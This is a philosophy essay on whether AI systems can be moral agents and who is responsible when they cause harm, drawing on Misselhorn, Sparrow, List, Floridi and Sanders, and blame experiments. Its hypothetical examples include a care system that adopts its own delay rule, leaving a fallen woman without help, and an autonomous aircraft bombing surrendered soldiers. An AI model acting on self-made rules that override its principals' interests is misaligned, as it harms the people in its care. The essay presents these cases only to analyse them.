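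Of the nine cases in the table, only the adult plainly qualifies. The dog cannot deliberate about what it ought to do, and the toddler cannot yet apply the rules. The language-model agent can produce text that looks like deliberation and usually gets the clear cases right, so its status depends on whether producing such text amounts to understanding.

The definition does not mention consequences, but Deborah Johnson's version of the standard view includes a final condition that the agent's behaviour has a morally important effect. Behdadi and Munthe set this condition aside because it shows only that an agent used its moral agency on a particular occasion. The repaired consequence condition avoids that criticism because it concerns a system's options instead of its actual effects. Even so, it adds little to the standard view, because anyone who can deliberate about right and wrong almost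 certainly has options that matter.

Himma's definition does not mention consciousness either, but he argues that each of the capacities presupposes it. He adds that it makes no sense to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame, however good it is at computing. In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, Torrance examines a similar position, the "Organic view", according to which robots built with current computing technology are unlikely to have feelings and so cannot be full moral agents.

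### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Behdadi and Munthe find two main arguments for requiring consciousness. One, about responsibility, is that praise and blame are pointless without it. The other is that moral decisions require conscious feeling. Semler replies to the second by arguing that an entity could have each of the capacities moral agency needs without being conscious.

The consciousness in question is phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of an experience, such as how pain feels. Semler accepts that moral agents need "access consciousness", which means only that information is available for memory and reasoning. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly like a human but feels nothing, would have only access consciousness.

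Action is the easiest capacity to separate from feeling. Someone who takes her passport to Zurich acts on the belief that Switzerland is a country, and holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling a longing for it. Moral concepts are harder to separate from feeling, since the concept of pain seems to involve knowing how pain feels. Semler points out that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when other people are hurt. An entity with only this concept could still know that pain is bad, that those who feel it want it to stop, and what its own duties are.

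The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can master the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions. He compares an unfeeling agent to a blind person with a device that identifies colours by their light frequencies. She could say which things are red but would not grasp why red excites people or blue calms them. Semler answers that the blind person would still have the concept of red and could learn from sighted people how colours affect them.

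Carissa Véliz argues that moral agents must feel the pull of moral reasons, not merely register them. People often feel this pull, and Semler grants that it helps them notice trouble and act quickly. But people also decide correctly when they feel nothing in particular, and sometimes their feelings mislead them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave better than soldiers because fear and frustration do not affect them.

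Research on empathy has seemed to support the other side. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, working out what others feel, from affective empathy, feeling it with them. She describes psychopaths as strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy, and autistic people as the reverse, and concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, and that even if they are not moral agents, the cause may be their wider difficulties in governing themselves.

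The more modest version of Véliz's claim is that a moral agent need not have felt every kind of pain but must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler's examples are weaker against this version. One is that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we cannot imagine being an octopus. But we do know what it is to suffer, and a being that had never felt anything would lack even that knowledge. Semler admits that all the people in these examples are conscious and that the case for unconscious moral understanding is partly speculative.

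Suppose a zombie has hurt someone, can explain why that was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies that it understands what it did. They have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and what feeling some pain itself would add. A critic can reply that the example assumes the zombie knows these things, which is the point in dispute. Neither side has a decisive argument, but consciousness seems more necessary for feeling remorse after hurting someone than for choosing a safer path to avoid hurting someone.

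Another argument against requiring consciousness is that people judge who is a moral agent without being able to inspect anyone's consciousness. Gudmunsen notes two good replies, that we have reason to believe other humans are conscious and that a concept can have conditions that are hard to verify. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the argument to non-humans, arguing that we assess their moral agency without knowing whether they are conscious. This version is more defensible, but people don't agree about the moral agency of unfamiliar kinds of machines either.

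Dropping the consciousness requirement would not by itself qualify language models as moral actors. In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that existing language models lack mental states, and so cannot act intentionally, whether having a belief means behaving in an interpretable pattern or having the right internal representations. Keshet reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of commitment. A person who forms the intention to keep a promise can later recognise that she failed. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer because nothing in the way they produce text amounts to endorsing the result.

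Keshet is right that picking text partly at random is not choosing, but an engineer can switch the randomness off, so his argument depends on the claim that nothing the model produces means anything to it. He supports this claim partly by noting that models learn only, or mostly, from text. That fits a chatbot better than an agent that changes a shop's code, sees the checkout fail and reverses the change. When such an agent corrects itself, it treats its output as a mistake, at least functionally. Keshet would say that this is still only more text, and the dispute is then about whether a functional counterpart of understanding is enough.

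### Can a machine be autonomous and respond to moral reasons?

Gudmunsen does not require consciousness and accepts that machines can respond to moral reasons, but still concludes that no present machine is a moral agent. On this account, a moral agent must be autonomous and adequately responsive to moral reasons, and artificial agents are seldom both.

Gudmunsen's main example is an imaginary Moral Decision Machine. It holds a large database of situations in which people made moral decisions. In a new situation, it finds a recorded one that matches in the relevant respects and does what the person did. The match need not be exact, so a record about a driver on the phone may apply to any distracted driver. Gudmunsen argues that such a machine would be about as responsive to moral reasons as the people whose decisions it copies.

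The problem is that the machine always defers to people's moral views. In Hills's example, Eleanor accepts that eating meat is wrong simply because a reliable friend says so. Many philosophers find this unsatisfactory, though they wouldn't mind if she relied on a friend for a train time. Hills says Eleanor lacks understanding and might not see that eating chicken is wrong too. Another explanation is that her moral beliefs don't express her own character. Gudmunsen thinks Hills's criticism doesn't apply to the machine, because it would judge the chicken case correctly, but that the criticism about character does, because none of the machine's values are its own. Gudmunsen extends this conclusion to systems that learn from human supervisors and, more hesitantly, to language models.

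A broader principle, which Gudmunsen calls Agentless Sources, says that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the "causal source" of it, meaning the earlier cause with the strongest and most stable connection to what the agent does. Designers are usually the causal source of what their machines do, because they would alter the design to get the same result if circumstances changed. Evolution and chance are not agents, so they do not count against autonomy. Animals are therefore normally autonomous, and so are humans, because their parents and teachers determine only some of what they do.

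A test that required both autonomy and an adequate response to moral reasons would exclude the dog, which is autonomous but does not respond adequately to moral reasons. It would also exclude nearly every machine that machine ethics was meant to cover. The language-model agent, for example, may respond well to moral reasons, but it is not autonomous because it gets its values from people.

Agentless Sources has some odd results. In a second version of Alfred Mele's story about Beth, she gets Ann's values by passing through an electrical field instead of from brainwashers. Gudmunsen accepts that only the brainwashers remove her autonomy, although she wakes up with the same new values either way. The terrier raises a similar problem, since people bred terriers to chase small animals. If the breeders are the causal source of the chasing, a terrier is less autonomous than a fox that chases rabbits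 in the same way.

The principle is also hard to apply to an agent that keeps its own notes. The developer wanted an agent that repairs software and would have retrained it until it did, so the developer seems to be the source of that behaviour. But the agent's habit of starting the database before each test came from one bad night in the shop and would disappear if someone deleted the note. Whether the agent is autonomous therefore depends on how its behaviour is described. The version of self-originality used in the table gives a more definite answer, because it depends on whether anyone planned the particular act, and nobody planned this one.

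Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve in computer simulations, with designers interfering as little as possible. Simple forms of cooperation might evolve this way, but moral concepts are much less likely to, since only one species on Earth has evolved them.

### Dropping the question

Behdadi and Munthe conclude from disputes like these that the search for conditions has gone wrong. In their review of the literature, they find that writers use so many different concepts of moral agency that many rival positions do not conflict. They also doubt that settling the dispute would help anyone decide what to do with an actual machine. They propose replacing the question of what makes something a moral agent with the question of how far machines should take part in practices in which people normally treat one another as moral agents, such as sharing responsibility for a task.

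On this approach, we might treat some machines like working dogs, which we train for particular jobs and trust within limits. We might treat more advanced machines like children, whom we hold to higher standards as they grow. How far we took this approach would depend on the value of the machine's work, the harm it could do and the effects on human relationships.

When we cannot tell whether something is a moral agent, Behdadi and Munthe recommend risking wrongly treating it as one over wrongly excluding it. But treating a system as a moral agent when it isn't one can also hurt people. If nurses come to treat a care system as a colleague with moral judgement, they may check on a patient less often than they should.

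They also acknowledge what they call a demarcation problem. A rule strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may exclude some humans who belong in it, such as people with severe intellectual disabilities, while a rule loose enough to include all those people may admit machines that don't belong. The combined test is too loose, since it admits the terrier and the learning autopilot. Himma's definition is strict enough that it may exclude some of the humans who belong.

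Accepting the proposal would mean giving up the combined test's claim that a system is a moral actor "if and only if" it meets certain conditions. A care system would no longer get a single verdict, since a hospital might let it decide how often to remind a patient about her pills but not whether to tell her family that she has stopped taking them. The answer would also depend on what people want from the machine, and some of them, including its manufacturer, would have an interest in the result. With the combined test, people would at least reach the same answer once they had agreed on a level of abstraction and on who counts morally.

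The facts behind the two conditions would still matter. Training only works on a system that learns, and giving reasons only works on one that can respond to them. The hospital would have to find out whether the care system changes with experience, whom it could hurt and what it can detect before letting it decide anything. Once it knew this, the hospital would not have to decide whether to call the system a moral actor.

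## Can the system itself be responsible for harm?

When a care system harms someone, people will want to know who is to blame, whether or not anyone calls the system a moral actor. Suppose a care system monitors an elderly woman at home. Three times it has rung her daughter because the woman was lying still, and each time the woman was asleep. The system writes in its notes that it should wait two hours before ringing. A week later the woman falls and breaks her hip, and she lies on the kitchen floor for two hours before the system rings her daughter.

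Nobody told the system to wait that long, and the delay made things worse for her, so there is a good case that the system passes the combined test. But passing the test would not show that the system is morally responsible for the delay.

### Four conditions

Misselhorn gives four conditions for moral responsibility, and an agent has to meet all of them:

- Free will: the action rests on the agent's free will.
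- Causation: the action would not have come about without the agent.
- Intention: the agent acted intentionally, or at least accepted the consequences.
- Knowledge: the agent knew the consequences, could have foreseen them, or could have found out with reasonable effort.

The care system meets the causal condition, because the phone would have rung sooner without its note. The abstract of Misselhorn's 2019 paper lists causation among the things machines lack, but her argument requires only the weaker claim that machines fail to meet at least one of the four conditions.

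Intention is less clear. The system did not aim to leave the woman on the floor, but an agent can also meet this condition by accepting a bad consequence. Suppose the system wrote in its notes that a longer wait would mean fewer false alarms but slower help after a real fall. It would then have weighed the risk and accepted it, at least functionally. A delivery robot that only minimises the length of its trips has not weighed or accepted a risk in this way.

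The system could also have found out that something was wrong by asking the woman through its loudspeaker whether she was all right. A human carer who skipped such an easy check would have no excuse. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) holds that a responsible agent must also have the concept of harm and recognise an effect as harmful, and he excuses children because they lack this knowledge. He thinks a machine could have such a concept coded into its rules or infer one from examples, though critics who doubt that machines understand moral concepts would doubt this too.

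Misselhorn sees free will as the clearest obstacle. She says that machines have none and considers it undisputed that they fail at least one of the four conditions, but some philosophers do dispute this. The care system arguably has free will by Christian List's standard, since it could have rung after ten minutes and it waited because of what it had written. Misselhorn doesn't think determinism would stop humans from being agents, so she needs a better reason to deny machines free will than the fact that their software determines what they do.

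She also denies machines responsibility because she thinks it requires consciousness and the capacity for self-reflection. The care system can revise a rule about phone calls, but it may never have considered whether sparing the daughter a false alarm is worth a risk to her mother.

### Agency without responsibility

For these reasons, Misselhorn says that AI systems have agency without responsibility, and adds that they so far cannot feel compassion or guilt.

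A critic can ask why functional counterparts are good enough for agency but not for responsibility. If a quasi-belief and a quasi-desire can make the care system an agent, then a quasi-intention and quasi-knowledge might make it responsible, at least in a functional sense. Misselhorn could answer that calling the system an agent only helps to explain its behaviour, whereas blaming it means expecting something of it, such as remorse, an apology or acceptance of worse treatment. If the system cannot care about any of this, blaming it seems pointless, even if its internal states explain the delay well.

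This answer is plausible, but it makes responsibility depend on what blame is for. If blame is only meant to change future behaviour, the daughter can do that by telling the system never to wait so long again.

### Is accountability more than causation?

Floridi and Sanders reach a similar position in different terms. They call an agent accountable if it is the source of a morally good or bad action, and responsible only if we can also praise or blame it. *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* (Tollon, 2019) explains the distinction with Floridi and Sanders' example of children. Parents recognise that an eight-year-old is the source of her bad behaviour and tell her off, but they do not judge her as they would an adult. Floridi and Sanders think that artificial agents can be accountable too, but that blaming them would be ridiculous because such agents lack the necessary psychological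 states.

They propose other ways to deal with a harmful artificial agent. People can monitor and modify it, move it to a disconnected part of the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. The care system's operator could remove the note, cut the system off from other homes, or erase it.

None of these measures requires an agent. If a hospital finds bacteria in a tap, it can fit a filter, shut off the pipe or remove the tap, and nobody thinks the tap is accountable. Floridi and Sanders can reply that their agents, unlike a tap, interact with their surroundings, change their own state and learn. Accountability then means causation by an agent, which is narrower than causation in general.

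The narrower category is useful for correcting the system. If the operator only deletes the note, the system will probably write it again after three more false alarms. To prevent that, the operator has to change what the system learns from a false alarm. However, we can't infer from this what the system owes the woman.

In everyday English, an accountable person also has to explain what they did, but Floridi and Sanders don't require this of an agent. It is easy to read more into their term than they intended because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the concept of moral responsibility sometimes overlaps with accountability, liability and blameworthiness.

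*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box" that would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and internal states. After an accident, investigators could use the recording to reconstruct how the robot reached its decision. But the recording alone wouldn't make the robot answerable to the people it harmed, just as a flight recorder doesn't make an aircraft answerable to passengers' families after a crash.

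### The argument from punishment

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a more direct argument against machine responsibility in a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People can hold something morally responsible only if they could punish it.
2. Punishment requires that its target can suffer from it.
3. Machines cannot suffer.
4. So people cannot hold machines morally responsible.

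Taken literally, the first premise is too strong. A bomber who dies in his own explosion is responsible for the other deaths, even though nobody can punish him. Sparrow's defenders can repair the premise by saying that a responsible agent must be the kind of thing that could deserve punishment, as the bomber was.

Tollon rejects the link altogether. He is responding to Floridi and Sanders, who also tie responsibility to having the right psychological response to punishment, but his example bears on Sparrow's argument too. Courts hold psychopaths responsible and send them to prison, even though psychopaths may not care about blame and punishment may not improve them. Prison still protects other people. Tollon argues that switching off or reprogramming a machine could also protect people, so a machine could be responsible without appreciating why anyone was punishing it.

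Tollon concedes that some philosophers would excuse psychopaths because they lack the usual moral feelings. But even if psychopaths are responsible, the example doesn't refute Sparrow. A psychopath who feels no remorse can still hate being in prison, whereas the care system would not mind being switched off. At most, Tollon has shown that responsibility doesn't require feeling guilty. The need to confine someone to protect the public is also weak evidence that they are responsible, since doctors isolate patients with dangerous infections without blaming them.

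Courtenage has a different objection to Sparrow, which is that we punish companies even though a company cannot experience punishment. This is a better counterexample, but a fine on a company usually harms its shareholders or employees, who can suffer, whereas an engineer can erase the care system without anyone feeling anything.

Whether a machine can be punished depends on the purpose of punishment. If the purpose is to change behaviour, a machine may be easier to punish than a person, because its developer can retrain it. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, retraining is no more a punishment than repairing a car. Sparrow's argument works best on the second view, but anyone who holds that view still has to show that blame is never appropriate without punishment. People often blame a friend for a broken promise without wanting the friend to suffer.

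Tollon also has a practical reason for allowing machines to be responsible. He takes an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a bank's algorithm rejects black mortgage applicants, although the bank has hidden their race from it. The algorithm may be using their addresses as a substitute for race, but it may be impossible in practice to find out. If its developers did nothing wrong, Tollon would allow the algorithm itself to be responsible, and he thinks this could help to compensate the victims.

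That argument gives a reason to want someone to be responsible, but not a reason to think that someone is. List points out that a hurricane does not become responsible for the damage it causes just because few people are to blame. The algorithm also has no money to compensate anyone.

### The comparison with companies

List thinks machines could be responsible in principle, and his argument starts from companies. In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been careless at every level. Yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster, and it did not hold the company itself responsible.

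List and the philosopher Philip Pettit hold that a company can have views and make decisions that differ from those of its members. Suppose a ferry company has three directors and a rule that a ship sails only if it has enough crew, its doors are sound and the weather is calm. The directors decide by majority vote whether each condition is met.

| | Enough crew? | Doors sound? | Weather calm? | Should it sail? |
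|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ship sails although every director thinks it should stay in port. The company's decision depends on the directors' votes, but none of them would have made it alone. List argues in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that some organised groups can be responsible over and above their members.

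A group needs more than a voting rule to be responsible for harm. According to List, a responsible agent must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to its judgements, have the information to make them or reasonable access to it, and have control over its choices. A company with a working ethics committee may meet these conditions. Outsiders can challenge its decisions with moral reasons, and it can answer them or change the decisions. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable".

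These conditions do not include consciousness or a single mind, and List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not meet them. He suggests that companies are already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of circuits. In 2021 he did not claim that any truly conversable AI system existed. The care system can discuss its two-hour rule, but to meet the conditions it would also have to change the rule because it accepted a good reason, not merely because the daughter's complaint was the latest text it received.

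List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. Even if this objection to the policy is correct, List could still be right that a machine might be responsible.

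A more basic weakness of the comparison is that companies consist of people. When a company responds to a moral argument or regrets a disaster, someone in it understands the argument, and some of its employees may feel the regret themselves. List accepts that a company's ability to respond to reasons may come from its members, but he replies that a machine could have the same ability through another mechanism. This is possible, but companies can't be evidence for it, because every responsible company that we know of has human members.

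Courtenage thinks responsibility depends on control. He compares the design of an artificial entity to covert manipulation like that in the Plum case. In his view, people may still be responsible when someone secretly limits their options, but not when someone plants their intentions. He argues that a machine has this excuse because its designers supply the beliefs and desires behind its choices, and so in effect plant its intentions. Founders shape companies too, but he thinks the excuse doesn't apply to a company because it acts through human members, who can choose freely.

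This contrast holds for a company whose staff can question its aims, but much less for one whose staff follow a manual and lose their jobs if they object. Courtenage accepts that a machine's design might be loose enough to leave the machine responsible. The care system's maker gave it the aim of looking after the woman, but not the two-hour rule. If design is an excuse, it excuses the system's aim much more clearly than the way the system pursued it.

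### Whom do people blame?

Psychologists and philosophers have also tested whether people blame machines. For *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They excluded those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly, which left 513 participants.

Participants read about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot able to take "his own decisions", and either knew about the pollution or did not. In one ending, the season was dry and many people became seriously ill. In the other, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. This gave 12 versions, with about 43 participants for each. Participants rated how wrong the action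 was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, on scales from 1 to 7.

Knowledge made by far the largest difference, accounting for about 22 per cent of the variation in blame after setting aside what the other factors explained. The kind of agent accounted for about 4 per cent and had no significant overall effect on ratings of wrongness. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot "knew" about the pollution as they were to say it of the human. When they could choose more cautious wording, such as "had information", they did not prefer it for the robot.

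Stuart and Kneer conclude that people did not generally blame the AI more or less than the human or the company. This understates a difference in their results, because participants blamed the robot significantly less than the human in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome. The exception was the combination in which Jarvis knew nothing and nobody suffered.

The robot also received less blame when people fell ill than when the rain saved them, although bad luck usually increases blame. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a real disaster makes people look for a human who is "really" responsible. But the difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). The groups were small, so this result needs confirmation. If it holds up, it matters for training, because Stuart and Kneer warn that a robot learning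 from people's blame could come to prefer actions with a higher risk of harm.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, compared an AI system with its developer and its user in three studies. In the first, 209 people read that an AI system had rejected a job applicant called Taylor. Depending on the version, the system gave no explanation, or its explanation was that Taylor lacked experience or that she was a woman. In the second, 406 people read about a hospital's AI system that classed Taylor as a non-critical patient despite signs of a heart attack. After eight hours she either received medication or died. The third study, with 538 people, added patients with signs of kidney failure and discrimination by race.

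A plain explanation did not change how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation increased blame most for the developer and less for the user, but across the three studies it had almost no effect on blame for the AI system. The patient's death increased blame most for the hospital. Participants seem to have treated the system's prejudice as a fault in the people who built it, whereas Stuart and Kneer's participants judged a robot's knowledge much as they judged a person's.

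Lima and colleagues also asked how far each party was obliged to make sure that the decision was correct. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average answers were:

| Study | AI system | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 2.66 | 4.10 | 4.03 |
| Heart attack | 3.26 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Heart attack or kidney failure | 3.27 | 4.33 | 4.93 |

The third study was also meant to test whether people blame a machine more when they think it acts independently. Some participants read that the AI system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. This hardly changed how independent they thought it was, so the study can't show whether self-originality affects blame.

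The strongest predictor of blame for the AI system was how participants explained their answers. Those who stressed the machine's own role rated its blame about 1.8 points higher, other things being equal, and those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine rated it about 1.4 points lower. A statistical model that included these explanations accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in blame, compared with 3 per cent without them. Lima and colleagues take this to show that people's general attitude to blaming machines matters most. However, they counted statements such as "the system is to blame" as stressing the machine's role, and anyone who writes that will give the machine a high rating. Some of the 44 per cent therefore comes from participants expressing the same judgement twice, once as a rating and once as an explanation.

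### What the ratings can settle

These experiments cannot show that a machine deserves blame. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge this, but add that blame is a social phenomenon and that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion decides whom people blame, but it can be wrong about who deserves it. Medieval European courts tried and executed pigs for killing children, and few people now think the pigs were guilty.

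A follower of the philosopher P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, would give the ratings more weight. Strawson explained responsibility through the attitudes people take towards one another, such as resentment and gratitude. On this view, facts about who is responsible may not be wholly separate from human practices. But those practices include excuses and corrections. Someone who resents the care system for the two-hour delay may stop when she learns that a technician had secretly set the rule. A rating given a minute after reading a short story records a first reaction, which might change with further information or argument. Participants in both experiments also had no way to question the machine, whereas the daughter could question the care system.

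The ratings are better evidence about the practical worry that a company could escape criticism by shifting blame to its machine. In the studies by Lima and colleagues, participants who stressed the machine's role blamed the developer slightly more than others did (by about 0.3 points) and blamed the user no less.

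## Which people are responsible for harm the system causes?

If blaming the care system for the two-hour delay is pointless, the woman's daughter will look for a person to blame. The developer did not choose the two-hour rule, and the company that runs the system may never have read the note that contains it. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is to blame in cases like this, and call the result a responsibility gap.

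Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a device will do, which gives users control over it. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Learning machines don't fit this division because no manual can describe behaviour the machine has yet to learn. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves its battery and then gallops into a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the child's parents only switched it on.

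*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a worse case, in which an uncrewed aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible, because they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not control what it learned later. He argues that the commanding officer is not responsible either, because the officer's orders influenced the aircraft's decision but did not determine it. He also rules out the aircraft, because it cannot suffer punishment.

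Put together, the argument runs:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they intended it, or if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Some autonomous systems, once they are running, cause harm that no person intended, could have foreseen or could control.
3. So no person is to blame for that harm.
4. The system cannot be to blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame.

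Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must therefore find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow adds the premise that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be responsible for it, and concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

A responsibility gap exists when even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. This is different from failing to find the culprit. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the example of someone who treads in chewing gum and will never find out who dropped it, though somebody is to blame. A gap also differs from cases like the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where many people contributed and it is hard to say how much blame each deserves.

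### Unpredictability and the case against the makers

Misselhorn calls a chess program an agent partly because its programmers can neither predict nor control its moves. Misselhorn also says that a responsibility gap arises when nobody programmed the machine to commit the violation, nobody could foresee the violation, and nobody had control of the machine after it started. So if the people who made a machine can't predict or control what it does, that supports calling it an agent and also weakens the case for holding them responsible.

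Sparrow says that the actions of autonomous agents "originate in them" and reflect their own ends, and that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. The first claim is close to self-originality. If Sparrow were right, the makers of any system that passed the combined test would be free of blame to the extent that the system was the source of its behaviour. The system could not be blamed either, so calling it a moral actor would be almost the same as saying that nobody is responsible for the harm it causes.

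A person can be responsible for harm even when the act that caused it originated in someone else. A client who hires a killer is also responsible for the murder, though the act originates in the killer. A father who leaves a loaded gun where his eight-year-old can reach it is responsible for what follows, even if the child decides for herself to pick it up. Sparrow compares programmers with parents whose children have left their care. That comparison suits a developer who has sold a robot and can no longer change it, but a company that can retrain its robot every week is more like a parent whose child still lives at home.

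The argument also relies on an ambiguity in the word "unpredictable". The developer of a delivery robot cannot predict which pedestrian it will hit, but may know roughly how many it will hit in a year. Knowing such a rate often makes someone responsible. If an engineer knows that a brake fails once in ten thousand stops, and could have fixed it cheaply but did not, she is to blame for the crash, even though she could not predict at which stop the brake would fail. Matthias considers such statistics but sets them aside. He says that 97 per cent of lifts working almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

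The repaired version of self-originality therefore depends on whether anyone planned the particular act, while blame for carelessness depends on whether someone could have foreseen an act of that kind. Nobody planned the gallop that injured the child, so it can originate in the robot dog. Sony's engineers may still be to blame if they could have foreseen that a robot that learns new ways to move might knock over a toddler.

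### Knowingly taking a risk

People are reckless when they knowingly take an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they fail to notice or prevent a risk that a reasonable person would have dealt with. Neither requires control at the moment of the harm. The 2025 handbook chapter describes a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he knew he might have one and chose to drive. According to *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, commanders who deploy autonomous weapons and people who use self-driving cars are in a similar position. They cannot know when an accident will happen, but they know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen.

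Sparrow and the chapter disagree about who is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians. Sparrow compares robots to child soldiers because children can make their own decisions in battle without fully understanding what they are doing. He says nobody is responsible for the deaths. The chapter predicts that most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible, which seems much closer to what people think. The officer is to blame for sending an armed child among civilians, even without foreseeing which of them would die.

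However, the chapter goes too far in suggesting that people are responsible whenever a risk they knowingly took turns into harm. Every driver knows that driving sometimes kills people, and most of us don't blame a careful driver who hits a child. The man with epilepsy is to blame because his risk was unreasonable. Using a learning machine may be reasonable. The fleet of 500 delivery robots, for example, is expected to injure about 30 people a year. Suppose vans making the same trips would injure 60. A firm that switches from vans to robots knowingly accepts 30 injuries a year, but it would be odd to call it reckless.

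Perhaps nobody is to blame for some of those 30 injuries. If so, the gap is real but familiar, because it arises whenever people take reasonable care and something still goes wrong. Matthias gives the example of a remote-controlled vehicle that falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. Learning makes such cases more common if it makes harm harder to foresee, but it does not excuse anyone who could have tested the machine and didn't.

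### Supervisors and signatures

Another reply treats the machine as a subordinate. The philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that self-driving cars and military robots typically pursue goals that people set, under the supervision of people who can stop them. The people in charge would then be responsible much as a manager is responsible for a trainee. Schulzke similarly answers Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* by placing responsibility within the military chain of command. An officer who sends out a poorly tested weapon and a general who approved it can each answer for their own decision, although neither of them chose the target.

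This works only if the supervisor is able to supervise. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that the duties of a role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. Requiring a passenger to take instant control of a self-driving car fails this standard because people can't do it. When organisations assign such duties anyway, the nearest human becomes what critics call a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent but point out that she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures.

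Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who thinks that armed robots might behave better than soldiers, proposes that someone accept responsibility in advance. His design for an autonomous weapon includes a "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, it notifies the operators that they are morally responsible for the operation, and they confirm this by entering their names and duty numbers. During the mission, any one person can stop an attack that the system has selected. An operator needs authorisation from a second person to order an attack that the system's ethical module has blocked.

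Misselhorn doubts that anyone can transfer moral responsibility at the push of a button. Much of what the weapon does depends on its programmers, and it would be unfair for them to escape blame because an operator typed in a number. The operator may also have no information except what the weapon supplies, and may trust the weapon's output over their own judgement because it has passed so many quality checks. Few people can watch a screen for hours and then intervene within seconds.

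These objections succeed against Arkin's claim about moral responsibility, but a signature can still create new duties. A woman who promises to pay for any window her neighbour's children break owes the money when they break one, even though she didn't break it herself. Similarly, an operator who signs may have to explain what happened and help put it right. But her signature can't make her blameworthy for a decision she had no realistic chance to prevent.

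### Would a gap matter?

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technologies. Peter Königs asks those who believe in gaps to say more exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. His first request is fair, since Matthias's and Sparrow's examples leave out what the makers had tested and what they could have learned from the tests. We can't tell whether Sony's engineers would be to blame for the galloping dog until we know whether they let a prototype run near children.

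John Danaher goes further and argues that a responsibility gap can be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or harms someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may be troubled by the decision for the rest of her life, and a machine that made it would spare her that. But the hospital's managers may also be glad to hand over the choice, especially if they had refused to buy a second ventilator.

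The 2025 handbook chapter argues that two purposes of holding people responsible can still be achieved when there is a responsibility gap. One is to prevent further harm. If the software that runs an online work platform wrongly blocks a worker's account, a programmer can often correct the fault even if no one deserves punishment. The other is to affirm the victim's worth, which the chapter suggests people can do in other ways, such as by holding a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon.

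The argument about prevention is sound for faults that someone can find and has a reason to fix. It is weaker if the platform loses nothing by blocking the wrong people, since the company may then look for the fault only because it fears blame. The funeral is a poor substitute for responsibility, because it doesn't tell the family whether anyone wronged the person who died. Families also hold funerals after heart attacks. Sparrow says that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why they acted as they did. Even if nobody was at fault, someone has to investigate and tell the family so.

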